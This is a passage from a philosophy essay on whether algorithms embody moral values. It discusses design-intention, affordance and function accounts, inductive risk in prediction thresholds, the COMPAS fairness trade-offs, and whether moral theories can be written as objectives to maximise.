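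The other problem is that intentions lie in the past, so it is unclear how an artefact's values could change. Van de Poel replies that design continues after a product is finished. If users develop a new use for it and teach that use to others, they have in effect redesigned it, and it may come to embody new values. If the clinic's managers began using the program to run down services in South, it would then embody that aim.

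This deals with change, but not with Tollon's further worry that if everything depends on what designers intended, the values seem to be in the designers' heads. Pitt would say much the same. The intention account and the neutrality thesis are closer than their supporters suggest, since in both, the value comes from what people wanted. They differ over whether a successful design makes it reasonable to credit the value to the product as well.

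### Values in what a program makes easy

Klenk's own proposal, from 2021, does not depend on intentions. It uses the term "affordance", which the psychologist James Gibson coined for what an object allows a creature to do. A chair affords sitting to an adult, but perhaps not to a baby. According to Klenk, an artefact embodies a value if it gives people, in certain conditions, an ability that there is reason to welcome, and a disvalue if there is reason to oppose that ability. An AK-47 gives almost anyone the ability to kill easily, so it embodies a disvalue whatever its designer hoped for, even if nobody ever fires it.

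The clinic's program lets its managers allocate 100 appointments while considering nothing about South except the figure 0.08. If there is reason to oppose that ability, the program embodies a disvalue, even if the managers have good intentions. It also lets them prevent as many admissions as possible, which there is reason to welcome, so the program embodies both a value and a disvalue.

Heyndels mentions a weaker form of the neutrality thesis, in which the two cancel out, but doubts that such a calculation makes sense. In the clinic, it would require an exchange rate between prevented admissions and fair access, and choosing that rate is a value judgement of the same kind as choosing South's weight in the objective.

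The main problem with affordances is that there are too many. Klenk discusses a comic film in which a murderer kills his victim with a spoon over many years. Spoons therefore afford killing, but it would be absurd to judge them badly for it. In reply, Klenk counts mainly what an artefact makes available to normal people in normal circumstances, though he concedes that nobody has defined "normal" without value judgements. In the clinic, people could disagree about whether a normal manager would check how South was doing before approving the result.

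The account also fits users better than bystanders, because it is built around what an object offers its users. The people of South never use the program, and the effect that matters to them is losing the ability to see a doctor. The account has to be extended to include them.

Tollon accepts the affordance account but thinks it should distinguish affordances by how strongly they encourage an action. A handgun and an AK-47 both make killing possible, but the AK-47 encourages it more strongly. Pension enrolment rules can differ in the same way. When the UK switched workplace pensions from opt-in to opt-out, participation among eligible private-sector workers rose by 37 percentage points, although workers were free to join or not under both systems.

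If Tollon is right, the objective function is only one place to look for values. Suppose one version of the clinic's software displays a single allocation with an "approve" button, while another displays several allocations and what each means for both districts. The first puts more pressure on a busy manager to send everything to North, even if both versions use the same mathematics to find the allocation that prevents most admissions.

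### Values in what a program is for

According to Miller, an artefact may be said to embody a value if its function is laden with that value, it needs certain physical features to perform the function effectively, and there is no other reasonable justification for those features. Drawing on work by the philosopher Eric Katz, he applies this test to the furnaces of the Nazi death camps. The furnaces had extra chambers for speed and did not keep the ashes of different people apart, because nobody was expected to bury the ashes.

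Few cases are as clear as that one. A city council could answer that the bars on its benches help older people stand up. The clinic's managers have a better answer, because their formula prevents more admissions than any other division would. Miller's test therefore does not show that the program embodies a disvalue. It doesn't show that the program is free of one either, because he offers the test only as a sufficient condition.

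Elsewhere in the paper, Miller more readily finds values that nobody intended. He describes an HP camera that tracked a white woman's face but not a Black man's, and early colour film that reproduced light skin better than dark skin. Photo laboratories calibrated the colours with a standard card showing a white woman. Miller thinks such failures can reveal the makers' tacit judgements about whose needs count. One could read the clinic's formula the same way if the managers left out South's other needs because it never occurred to them to ask.

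Heyndels reaches the same result more directly. An artefact's intended function is what its designers or users want it to do, but it can also have functions that nobody intends. Philosophers say an artefact has a system function when it contributes to what a larger system does, as a battery contributes to a car's ability to carry people. A camera that fails on dark skin contributes to a larger pattern of social inequality. Heyndels argues that the camera therefore goes against the value of fairness, whatever its makers wanted.

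The answer for the clinic would then depend on facts about South that are not in the program. If South is a poor district with few doctors, the program adds to an existing inequality and has a disvalue. If South is rich and its residents have plenty of other doctors, the program may have no disvalue, even though its code and allocation are the same.

Heyndels acknowledges that many things have system functions. Even a water bottle on someone's desk contributes to the global economy. The printer that produces the clinic's schedule also contributes to South's disadvantage, but nobody would call the printer unjust. One way to distinguish the printer from the algorithm's objective is to ask what would happen if the clinic replaced each of them. Replacing the printer would not change how many appointments South gets, while a different objective could give it 40 or more.

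A defender of neutrality could still reply that everyone agrees algorithms affect things people value, that an effect on inequality is one more example, and that calling this effect an embodied value only renames it. This seems the most serious objection to Heyndels's treatment of unintended functions. The printer test answers only part of it, because the test shows that the program's design helps to cause the inequality but not that the value itself is in the program.

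### Who answers for what happens to South?

Pitt thinks that people who deny that machines are neutral are looking for something to blame. He argues that machines do not make anyone do anything, so a person who uses one to do harm cannot hold it responsible. Miller replies that people can also avoid blame by claiming neutrality, as arms dealers do when they call weapons neutral tools. The clinic's managers could blame the algorithm, and a company that sold it could blame the managers. The seller of the health-cost risk score defended itself in a similar way to such a company, stressing that doctors were supposed to rely on their own knowledge of each patient.

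The accounts differ on whose conduct to examine. Pitt would question the managers who adopt the allocation. On van de Poel's account, the designers must redesign the program once they can see that the harm is systematic, even though they did not build unfairness into it, so the important question is who knew and did nothing. On Klenk's account, the designers' choices are a concern from the first day, because they decided what the software would make easy. Heyndels argues that ignorance can itself be blameworthy, and that people who create new technologies for wide use have a heavy responsibility to find out what harm could result. That would apply to anyone who could have looked up South's access to doctors and didn't.

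These are differences of emphasis more than strict implications. A builder who carelessly leaves a hole in a pavement is to blame if someone falls in, whether or not the hole embodies a disvalue. Similarly, someone could agree with Pitt that the program is neutral and still blame its designers for negligence, or agree with Klenk that it embodies a disvalue and excuse designers who could not have foreseen it. None of these philosophers proposes holding the program itself responsible. Van de Poel explicitly denies that AI systems are moral agents, and Heyndels holds that people are the proper targets of blame.

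### Does "embedding" give the wrong picture?

Other critics, who study science and technology as social activities, reject both sides' way of putting the question. They argue for co-production, the view that technology and society shape each other. Talk of embedding a value suggests that the value is finished before an engineer inserts it, but values are abstract, people have to interpret them, and the interpretations change. Respect for persons, for instance, did not come to require informed consent from patients in medical experiments until the 1970s.

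Technology can help change values. Tollon gives the example of military drones. A soldier on the battlefield who does what is right often risks injury or death, so physical and moral courage used to go together. A drone operator can show moral courage by refusing an unlawful order, but does so from a safe distance. A United States proposal to award medals to drone operators led to public disagreement about whether they deserved them. Something similar could happen in the clinic on a smaller scale. After several years of counting prevented admissions, the staff might begin to use the word "need" for whatever the program counts, which would make it harder for them to notice when the program neglects someone's needs.

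The critics also deny that code produces value-laden results by itself. They cite work by Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) on an advertisement for jobs in science and technology. The advertisement was meant to be gender-neutral and nothing in it favoured men, but fewer women than men saw it on a social network. Advertisers compete hard to reach young women, which makes it expensive to show them advertisements, so a system that kept costs down showed this one to men instead. With different bidders, the same code would have produced a different result. The critics conclude that people attribute values to a whole arrangement of software, users and institutions, and that anyone who looks for values in the code alone will expect too much from rewriting it.

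Van de Poel can accept much of this. He includes people and institutions in the system, recommends continuous monitoring and redesign, and warns that a system that adapts as it runs may "disembody" a value its designers gave it. But he still describes designers as starting with a value and then building it in. Co-production better describes the clinic, where the managers might have had no view about fairness between districts until they saw the program's first allocation and had to form one.

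The code still matters. If the managers keep the same staff, patients and budget and change only the program, by adding the constraint s ≥ 40, South gets 40 appointments instead of none. The critics grant that artefacts have characteristics that give people reasons to attribute values to them, so they disagree with van de Poel mainly about where to draw the boundary of "the system".

### What turns on the dispute

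The evidence an inspector should collect depends on which account they use. To apply van de Poel's account, the inspector would read design documents and interview the people who wrote them. For Klenk's account, watching managers use the software would be more useful. For Heyndels's account, the inspector would need data on who could see a doctor in South before and after the clinic introduced the program. An inspector who stopped after the interviews could clear the program solely because the people involved had good intentions.

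Miller thinks that belief in neutrality is also harmful because it lets engineers leave moral questions to somebody else. He cites Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and armaments minister, who later wrote that he had exploited "the technician's often blind devotion to his task". Speer's remark is evidence that the belief can be dangerous, but the belief could still be true. Pitt, who thinks values are found in people, could consistently tell engineers to examine their own values.

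Miller also argues that if some artefacts are evil in themselves, nobody should build them even in an emergency, whereas a defender of neutrality has to weigh their good uses against their bad ones. He assumes that a neutral artefact must have some good uses. But a defender can hold that only uses have value and still refuse to build an artefact because all its likely uses are terrible.

His point about time is stronger. Artefacts often outlast the people who made them, and changing them later can be very hard. Making the New York subway accessible to disabled people would now mean digging much of it up. In 2016, 1970s computers running on eight-inch floppy disks still helped control the US nuclear arsenal. Organisations put off replacing old software partly because nobody remembers why it works as it does. The clinic's formula could likewise remain in use after every manager who chose it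 has retired.

The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. Supporters of Peterson and Spahn's "weak" neutrality thesis, as Tollon describes it, accept that an artefact can change how we should judge an action. If a terrorist presses a button on a suitcase, for example, it matters morally whether there is a bomb inside. Supporters can therefore also accept that the objective of the clinic's program matters, and that the people who chose it should be able to defend it. Pitt's view adds a reason to review old software. If values exist only in people, and the people who chose the program's objective have left, perhaps nobody now at the clinic has ever endorsed the rule the program follows.

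## Could a system that aims only at accuracy be free of moral values?

It is easy to argue that the clinic's allocation program embodies values, because its managers openly chose to count prevented admissions. A defender of neutrality would have a stronger case with a model that only predicts which of the clinic's patients will go into hospital within a year. Such a model would not divide anything between North and South, and its engineers would want only correct predictions.

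In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson asks whether even a superhuman engineer with no selfish interests could build a value-free algorithm for real-world use. She sets aside the common objections that the records may be biased, that someone may misuse the predictions, or that engineers have employers to please. To give neutrality its best chance, she considers only the inference, the step from known cases to new ones.

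The defender can accept that an inference needs more than facts. Under the value-free ideal in philosophy of science, scientists may also use epistemic standards, which concern truth and knowledge. Thomas Kuhn's list of these standards includes accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. On this view, moral and political values can influence which questions scientists study, but should not influence which answers they accept.

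### More than one rule fits the data

Suppose that everyone over 70 in the clinic's records went into hospital, nobody under 60 did, and the records contain no one in between. A rule that predicts admission for everyone aged 61 or over fits these records perfectly, and so does a rule that predicts it for everyone aged 69 or over, but they give different predictions for a patient of 65. Philosophers call it underdetermination when the data fit more than one rule in this way. Records of patients in their sixties might show which prediction is right, but other rules would fit the new records equally well and give different predictions for someone else.

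Rules that fit the data imperfectly can also be equally accurate. *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018) examined COMPAS, a commercial program that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. COMPAS collected 137 features, yet a simple linear predictor was just as accurate. Two rules can be right equally often and still be wrong about different people, so a defendant's score may depend on which rule the court uses.

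To choose between rules that fit the data, an engineer has to assume something that is not in the data, such as that risk rises smoothly with age. A cleverer method would not avoid this, because the "no-free-lunch" theorems show that for any learning algorithm there are possible situations in which it will probably do badly.

It is less clear that the assumption has to be moral. Drawing on the philosopher Helen Longino, Johnson argues that nobody can cleanly separate epistemic standards from moral and political ones. Kuhn's standard of consistency favours new theories that agree with accepted ones. Longino proposed an opposing standard of novelty, which favours theories that differ from accepted ones. If accepted theories have ignored women, a scientist who insists on consistency helps to preserve that neglect, while one who prefers novelty may hope to end it. Choosing between the two standards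 therefore takes a political judgement, and defending the choice by appeal to Kuhn's own list of standards would be circular.

Johnson also argues that a standard such as simplicity takes on the values of the society that uses it. Her example is the sleeping pill Ambien, which US regulators approved in 1992. The trials did not account for average differences between men's and women's metabolism, and the recommended dose was the same for both. Twenty years later, researchers found that women were getting nearly twice as much as they should, and many still had enough of the drug in their blood the next morning to make driving dangerous. According to Johnson, the original researchers preferred a simple theory with one kind of patient, and they took that patient to be male because their society favoured men.

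The example shows that social values can lead scientists into error. It is weaker evidence that accuracy is itself a moral standard. The assumption behind the dose was false, so a scientist who cared only about accuracy would have had good reason to reject it.

### Assumptions that someone believes are true

Sterkenburg, who revised his reply in December 2025, thinks that parts of this argument are hasty. An engineer may adopt an assumption simply because it seems true. In an example he borrows, a chemist who believes that each crystalline substance has one characteristic form can examine a single sample of a salt and conclude that other samples will have the same form. The sample alone does not support that conclusion, so the chemist also relies on a belief about crystals.

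The engineers who built the postcode reader did much the same. They assumed that a feature worth detecting in one part of an image was probably worth detecting in others, and they designed the network accordingly. They also kept the number of adjustable parameters low, because learning theory suggested that this would make the network more likely to classify new images correctly.

Sterkenburg separates such assumptions from general learning rules, such as choosing the model with the least error on the training data. Theorists have proved that, under certain conditions, this rule will probably find a model close to the best one available. An engineer in any society can cite that proof, but it assumes that all the data come independently from one unchanging source. This assumption is sometimes false, and theorists adopt it partly because it makes the mathematics easier.

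He also answers the charge of circularity. Even if no epistemic reason can ultimately justify learning from experience, it does not follow that a moral reason can. If it did, moral values would solve the problem of induction, Hume's puzzle about what justifies drawing conclusions about future cases from past ones.

But Sterkenburg does not conclude that algorithms are value-free. The postcode engineers could not train their network directly on the number of misread digits, because gradient descent needs a measure that changes smoothly. They used the average squared error instead, which was convenient but not required by their concern for accuracy. Every working system involves choices like this. He leaves open whether such practical reasons belong with ethical and social values. They do differ, since saving computing time is not in itself a moral aim, but it becomes a moral matter when the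 quicker method makes more mistakes about some people than about others.

Sterkenburg seems to have the better case on this part of the dispute. Engineers can have reasons that concern only truth, even though the data fit many rules. But he barely discusses the argument that he says philosophers generally regard as the strongest.

### How sure is sure enough?

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Johnson's version of Rudner's example, engineers should demand more confidence in a design for seat-belt buckles than in one for trouser belts. The risk of harm from accepting a false conclusion or rejecting a true one is called inductive risk. In 2000 Heather Douglas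 extended the argument to earlier steps in research, because choices of methods, data and interpretation also affect which errors scientists are likely to make.

We can make the argument exact for a predictive model. Suppose the clinic's model estimates each patient's probability p of going into hospital, and a nurse visits those whose risk is high enough. A false alarm is a visit to someone who would have stayed well. A miss is a failure to visit someone who then goes into hospital. Let F be the loss from a false alarm and M the loss from a miss, and assume that correct decisions cause no loss.

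If the nurse visits, the expected cost is (1 − p)F, because the visit is a false alarm with probability 1 − p. If the nurse stays away, the expected cost is pM. Visiting is the better choice when

pM > (1 − p)F, or equivalently p > F / (F + M)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. A patient with a 30 per cent risk gets a visit only under the second threshold, although the model's prediction is the same.

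Data do not determine the ratio of M to F. Records can show that a typical miss leads to six nights in hospital and that a false alarm takes an hour of a nurse's time, but not how many wasted hours are worth accepting to prevent those six nights. If the clinic surveyed its patients and used the ratio they prefer, it would be deciding that their opinion should count rather than, say, that of the taxpayers who pay for the nurses.

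An engineer who maximises the share of correct predictions gives missed cases and false alarms equal weight, even if they declined to set a ratio between the two. Suppose 10 people in 1,000 have cancer. A model that classifies everyone as healthy is right 99 per cent of the time. A model that finds all 10 cancers but wrongly flags 30 healthy people is right only 97 per cent of the time. An engineer who went by accuracy alone would therefore choose the first model, which misses every cancer.

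Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, argues that such judgements enter while engineers are building a model as well as when someone uses it. Engineers can give the training procedure a table that sets a penalty for each kind of error. In his example, a bank sorts loan applicants into low and high risk. A bank keen to grow will worry more about rejecting good customers, while a cautious one will worry more about bad loans. Different penalties produce different models from the same past records. The ratio between the penalties therefore affects the weights that a model gives to income or savings, as well as the final cutoff.

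Karaca argues that one step is free of social values. Once someone has chosen the test data and a measure of performance, how well the model's predictions match the data is a matter of fact. Whether the match is good enough to use the model is a further question. This seems right, but he also says the reasons for preferring one measure over another are purely epistemic, which is harder to accept. Plain accuracy is a poor measure for the cancer model largely because missing a cancer is worse than causing a false alarm.

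Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, argues that machine-learning systems are value-laden in much the same way as human decisions, because designing them involves trade-offs. According to Sterkenburg, Biddle finds these trade-offs at every stage, from framing the problem and choosing the data to deciding how much to reveal about the finished system. Biddle and Karaca take positions between Sterkenburg's and Johnson's. They identify particular places where social values enter, which Sterkenburg does not try to do, but neither of their arguments depends on Johnson's claim that the distinction between epistemic and moral standards breaks down.

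### Two measures of fairness in the COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument about such trade-offs concerned COMPAS, a program developed by Northpointe (later renamed Equivant). Judges across the United States used its scores when deciding on bail, sentences and parole. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed more than 7,000 cases and found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as White defendants. The program's supporters replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race.

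Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides could be right. In ProPublica's data from Broward County, Florida, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of White defendants were arrested again within two years. These shares are the groups' base rates, though rearrest is only a proxy for committing another crime. Among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS rated 45 per cent of Black defendants and 23 per cent of White defendants high-risk (the false-positive rate). Among those who were arrested again, it rated 28 per cent of Black defendants and 48 per cent of White defendants low-risk (the false-negative rate).

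But nearly the same share of Black and White defendants whom COMPAS rated high-risk reoffended. The published rates imply that this share, called precision, was about 62 per cent for Black defendants and about 59 per cent for White defendants.

Chouldechova connected these quantities in one equation, where p is the base rate:

false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − false-negative rate)

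The equation can be derived by counting people. Suppose a tool assesses two groups of 1,000 defendants, with reoffending base rates of 50 and 30 per cent. In both groups, it flags 60 per cent of reoffenders and has a precision of 0.6.

In the first group 500 people reoffend, and the tool flags 300 of them. These are 60 per cent of everyone it flags, so it also flags 200 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, a false-positive rate of 40 per cent. In the other group 300 people reoffend. The tool flags 180 of them and 120 of the 700 who do not, a false-positive rate of about 17 per cent. A person who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged as high-risk in the first group, even though the tool has the same precision and finds the same share of reoffenders in both.

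If base rates differ and precision is equal, the two groups cannot have both the same false-positive rate and the same false-negative rate, unless the tool makes no false alarms at all. As Johnson points out, this is true of any way of making decisions, including a judge's own judgement. Something has to be unequal, and people can choose what. These are three of the possibilities for the invented groups:

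| What is equal in both groups | Base rate | Reoffenders flagged | Non-reoffenders flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and share of reoffenders flagged | 50% | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| | 30% | 60% | 17% | 60% |
| Both error rates | 50% | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| | 30% | 60% | 40% | 39% |
| Precision and false-positive rate | 50% | 26% | 17% | 60% |
| | 30% | 60% | 17% | 60% |

If both error rates are equal across the groups, a high-risk rating is much weaker evidence that someone in the second group will reoffend, so a judge who treated all ratings alike would detain people in that group with less reason. If precision and the false-positive rate are equal instead, the tool misses about three-quarters of reoffenders in the first group, and some of their future victims may live in the same neighbourhoods as them.

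### Why the choice of measure is a moral one

A judge who knows a defendant's rating wants to know how likely that defendant is to reoffend, so precision matters most to the judge. Defendants who will not reoffend care most about the false-positive rate, which is their chance of being rated high-risk anyway. Both figures are correct, but someone who knew both would still have to decide whose complaint was more serious. Chouldechova therefore calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

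How much an unequal rate matters also depends on what happens to the people with high scores. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives every high-risk defendant a longer sentence than every low-risk one. If the difference were 12 months, then at Broward County's false-positive rates, Black defendants who did not reoffend would serve about 2.6 months more on average than White defendants who did not. But some courts use risk scores to decide who gets help to avoid reoffending, and there the same gap would give Black defendants more of the help.

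Using one threshold for every defendant does not avoid the choice. When base rates differ between groups, a single threshold will generally produce unequal error rates, so choosing it means accepting them. Its appeal is that it treats people with the same predicted risk alike. The threshold formula supports it if a given probability means the same thing in both groups and everyone agrees on the relative weight of the two kinds of error.

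A wrong rating may also harm some people more than others. Johnson cites the philosopher Clinton Castro, who observes that Black people already bear disproportionate burdens in the US criminal justice system. A wrongful high-risk rating may then do more harm to a Black defendant than to a White one, which would be a reason to demand more certainty before rating a Black defendant high-risk. Supporters of risk scores also appeal to harm, since they think judges would make more biased decisions without the scores. Evidence could show whether they are right about judges, but not how to weigh the harms.

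There is no reason to expect one measure to suit every case. A method by the statisticians Johndrow and Lum, discussed by Johnson, gives Black and White defendants the same distribution of predicted risk. They chose it partly because arrest records exaggerate differences in crime between the races. The same method would look misguided for men and women, because women commit fewer crimes overall. Equal rates for whole groups can also hide unequal rates within them, as Chouldechova points out, so someone has to decide how finely to divide people before comparing them. In Broward County, false-positive rates for Black and White defendants differed even among people with few previous offences and only minor charges.

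### Could the developer leave the values to someone else?

In 1956 Richard Jeffrey answered Rudner by arguing that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and let other people decide what to do. Jeffrey imagined a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor about to vaccinate a child and a vet about to vaccinate a monkey need different levels of confidence that the batch is safe, so a scientist who declared it "safe" or "unsafe" would be deciding for both.

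Developers of risk scores can say the same. Northpointe's guide for practitioners placed COMPAS at the assessment stage and left practitioners to interpret the results and make a plan. This division of labour has advantages. If the clinic's model estimates a risk of 30 per cent, one manager can arrange nurse visits using a threshold of 20 per cent, while another can use a higher threshold for a treatment with serious side effects. The developer does not have to guess either threshold.

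Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.3 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.3, and could be wrong about that too. Jeffrey's supporters answer that having a degree of confidence does not involve accepting a hypothesis. Johnson allows that this answer may work better for computers than for scientists, who are poor at reasoning with exact probabilities. Even so, the number depends on earlier choices. The two rules about age fitted the clinic's records equally well but give different risks for the 65-year-old patient. An engineer may have epistemic reasons for such choices, but Sterkenburg accepts that in practice other reasons always play a part too, and a user who sees only "30 per cent" cannot tell what they were.

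The proposal also requires a model that leaves the threshold open. Karaca's bank model outputs "accept" or "reject" with no probability, and the costs of errors have already shaped its weights, so the bank cannot undo the developer's judgement by moving a cutoff. Johnson adds, more generally, that most machine-learning programs are meant to automate decisions. If no one reviews a prediction before it is acted on, whoever wrote the program has set the threshold. Even when someone does, the score may still strongly influence the decision, and Johnson cites research in which risk scores swayed judges' rulings.

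Leaving thresholds to users also creates a moral problem. If each judge privately chooses a threshold, two defendants with the same record and the same score may get different treatment because they appeared before different judges. A court system could prevent this by setting one threshold for all its judges, but it would then have to justify its choice.

Another option is for the developer to set the ratio and publish it. A hospital that disagreed could then ask for a different version or refuse to buy the model. Karaca shows why the complexity of modern networks is no excuse for not publishing the ratio. Nobody can follow how training adjusts all the weights in a large network, but people chose the training data, the loss function and how much each kind of error should count beforehand, and others can find out what they chose. This is harder when the design is a trade secret, as it was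 in *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin case Biddle examines about proprietary risk scores in sentencing. Developers also cannot disclose a judgement they never noticed making, and an engineer who maximised accuracy may not realise that this meant counting all errors equally.

Publishing a ratio lets people argue about it but does not show that it is right. Suppose the clinic announces that it treats a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm. A patient with a 19 per cent risk, who got no visit and ended up in hospital, can work out that the threshold was 20 per cent, and that if the clinic had treated a miss as five times as bad, the threshold would have been about 17 per cent and the nurse would have come.

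## Can every moral view be written as something to maximise?

Two of the clinic's managers could disagree over whether a missed patient is four or five times as bad as a false alarm, but they would only be disagreeing about a number. Somebody else might reply that no number is right, because nobody should weigh a sick person's claim to a visit against an hour of a nurse's time. If an optimisation problem cannot express that view, then deciding to optimise favours some moral theories before anyone has chosen an objective. Laufer and colleagues observe that objectives suit utilitarian ways of thinking, which treat value as quantifiable and, to some extent, predictable. Several philosophers think that optimisation excludes far fewer moral views than this suggests.

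### Putting the rule into the outcome

Consequentialism is the view that an act is right if and only if no alternative has a better outcome. Its best-known version, utilitarianism, ranks outcomes by their total pleasure minus pain. On many rival theories, breaking a promise or killing an innocent person can be wrong even if it increases that total. Consequentialising one of these theories means finding a ranking of outcomes such that picking the highest-ranked outcome always gives the same verdicts as the original theory.

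Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, quotes James Dreier's 1993 recipe, which treats whatever features of an action a moral theory considers relevant as features of the outcome. If a theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise counts as a bad consequence. The recipe works because these philosophers use "outcome" to cover everything that would be true if the person acted, including the act itself.

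The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes an almost mechanical way to write a moral view as something to maximise, which is to rank the outcome of every permitted act above the outcome of every forbidden one. A programmer could do the same by scoring permitted options 1 and forbidden options 0. An optimiser with this objective would never choose a forbidden option if a permitted one was available. But the programmer would have to know which options were permitted before writing the scores, so the optimiser would contribute nothing to the moral reasoning.

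Philosophers restate moral theories this way for different reasons. Douglas Portmore wants to avoid utilitarianism's harsher verdicts while keeping what he finds attractive in consequentialism, the thought that people may always bring about the outcome they ought to prefer. Dreier thinks that a theory and its restated version are the same view in two notations, like a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. Seth Lazar, whose reason is the closest to an engineer's, wants to use decision theory, the mathematics of choice, to work out what a theory of duties implies when nobody knows for certain what will happen.

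### One killing to prevent two

Suppose someone else will kill two innocent people unless you kill one. Many people think you must not kill that person. But if each killing scores −1, killing one person scores −1 and refusing scores −2, so an optimiser would kill. A heavier penalty doesn't change the choice, because −1,000 is still better than −2,000. Robert Nozick called minimising total rights violations a "utilitarianism of rights". He objected that rights limit what each person may do, even when violating one would reduce that total.

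Consequentialisers answer with a ranking that differs from person to person. They argue that you have a special responsibility for your own actions, so you ought to count your own killings more heavily than other people's. Suppose each of yours counts k times as much. Refusing to kill one person to stop someone else from killing two is then better whenever k is more than 2. But if k is 3, you ought to kill one person to stop someone else from killing four. For the duty not to kill to hold however many lives are at stake, k has to be infinite. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes roughly this treatment of an absolute ban on lying, with each person assigning infinite disvalue to their own lies. But an infinite penalty works badly under uncertainty. It is still infinite when multiplied by any probability above zero, so a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone counts as much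 as near certainty.

Brown has a different objection. He proves that one complete ranking of outcomes can reproduce a theory's verdicts only if the theory meets three conditions:

- The same options are right whoever is choosing.
- Every situation contains at least one right option.
- If one option is right and another wrong in the same situation, the wrong one does not become right in any other situation where both are available.

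Rights that limit each person's own conduct break the condition that the ranking of outcomes be the same whoever is choosing. If only Anna violates a right in one outcome and only Ben does in another, Anna ought to choose the second and Ben the first, so no single ranking fits both choices. Brown concludes that on such a theory there is no one thing, "the good", that everybody ought to maximise.

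This matters less to engineers than to philosophers, because engineers can give a program a ranking made for one agent, though they still have to decide who the agent is. Suppose a company sells delivery robots and gives each one an objective that counts only the injuries the agent causes. If the agent is the individual robot, it will not injure one pedestrian to stop two of the company's other robots from injuring one each, but it will if the agent is the whole fleet.

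Even a ranking that gives the right verdict may give the wrong reason for it. Christopher Howard argues that killing is wrong because of the value of the potential victim, whereas the restated theory appeals to a self-indulgent preference for keeping one's own hands clean. Portmore replies that the respect you owe the victim can explain why you ought to prefer not to kill. Nobody could settle this disagreement by inspecting a program, because its scores would be the same on either account.

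Some theories also allow moral dilemmas, situations in which every option is wrong. If violating a right is always wrong, someone who cannot avoid violating one will act wrongly whatever they do. A complete ranking of a finite list always has at least one option at the top, so a theory that permits any top-ranked option rules dilemmas out. Brown finds dilemmas implausible and counts it in consequentialism's favour that it excludes them. The philosopher Martin Peterson has suggested keeping them by ranking options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A, so that every option is beaten by another. No objective function can represent such a circle, because A's score would have to be higher than itself.

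### When no number will do

An objective function gives each option a real number. Of any two real numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, so the function's ranking of the options is complete. If x is larger than y and y is larger than z, then x is larger than z, so the ranking is also transitive. For a finite list of options, an objective function can produce any complete and transitive ranking. The programmer scores the worst option 1, the next worst 2, and so on, giving tied options the same score.

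When options vary continuously, some moral rankings cannot be written as something to maximise. Suppose a hospital ranks treatment plans by the patient's chance of survival, and considers comfort only when two plans offer exactly the same chance. This ranking is called lexicographic because a dictionary orders words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match. In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu pointed out that no real-valued function can represent a ranking like this. Suppes (1955) noted the result in *Decision Processes*, a review of the book that contained it. *Utility Maximization 2*, by Dean, gives a short proof for economics students.

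Suppose some function u ranks every plan correctly by giving it a score u(a, c), where a is the plan's survival chance and c is its comfort.

1. Take two plans with the same survival chance a, one with comfort 1 and the other with comfort 2. The more comfortable plan must score higher, so u(a, 2) > u(a, 1), which leaves a gap between the two scores.
2. Now take any higher survival chance b. Even the less comfortable plan at b must beat the more comfortable one at a, so u(b, 1) > u(a, 2). The gap for b therefore lies entirely above the gap for a, and no two gaps overlap.
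3. Every gap on the number line, however narrow, contains a fraction made of two whole numbers. Each survival chance therefore has at least one fraction that belongs to no other.
4. Mathematicians can arrange all the fractions in a numbered list, but they have proved that nobody can do this with all the points between 0 and 1. There are not enough fractions for every survival chance to have its own, so the function u cannot exist.

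Giving survival an enormous weight does not solve the problem. Suppose the hospital maximises 1,000,000a + c, where a is the chance of survival and c is comfort. A plan that raises the chance of survival by one in ten million gains 0.1, while a plan that adds one unit of comfort gains 1, so the hospital chooses comfort. A larger weight would shrink the difference in survival that a unit of comfort can outweigh, but would not eliminate it.

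Banerjee (2018), in *On the Representability of a Class of Lexicographic Preferences*, extends the result to other rankings. One of his examples amounts to ranking outcomes for two people by total benefit and, when totals are equal, preferring the more equal division. This is a fairly natural moral view, but no single real-valued objective can represent it when benefits vary continuously.

An objective can represent some strict priorities. Shi, Wang and Zhang (2020) prove in *On the Utility Function Representability of Lexicographic Preferences* that an objective can do so exactly when the levels of every quantity except the least important could be put in a numbered list. If the hospital counts deaths in whole numbers and measures comfort from 0 to 1, it can maximise comfort minus twice the number of deaths. One fewer death adds 2, while comfort can add at most 1. The duty not to kill fits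 this pattern as long as the agent counts killings. Once the agent has to consider the chance of killing someone, as Lazar's project requires, the most important quantity is continuous again.

A computer stores only finitely many numbers, so Debreu's result does not strictly apply to the values inside it. A program can also avoid a single score by maximising survival first and then picking the most comfortable of the tied plans. But the hospital still has to decide how finely to measure survival. If it rounds to the nearest per cent, plans with chances of 70.1 and 70.4 per cent tie, and the program picks the more comfortable one. If it keeps ten decimal places, plans will almost never tie, and comfort will almost never affect the choice. Someone therefore has to decide what difference in survival is too small to matter, even though giving survival strict priority was supposed to make that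 decision unnecessary.

### Options that are neither better, worse nor equal

A ranking can also be incomplete. Suppose the clinic has money for either a hospice room or speech therapy for children, and a manager who has studied both thinks that neither is better. The two need not be equally good. If they were, adding a more comfortable chair for visitors to the hospice room would make it better than the therapy. Yet the manager may still think that neither the improved room nor the therapy is better.

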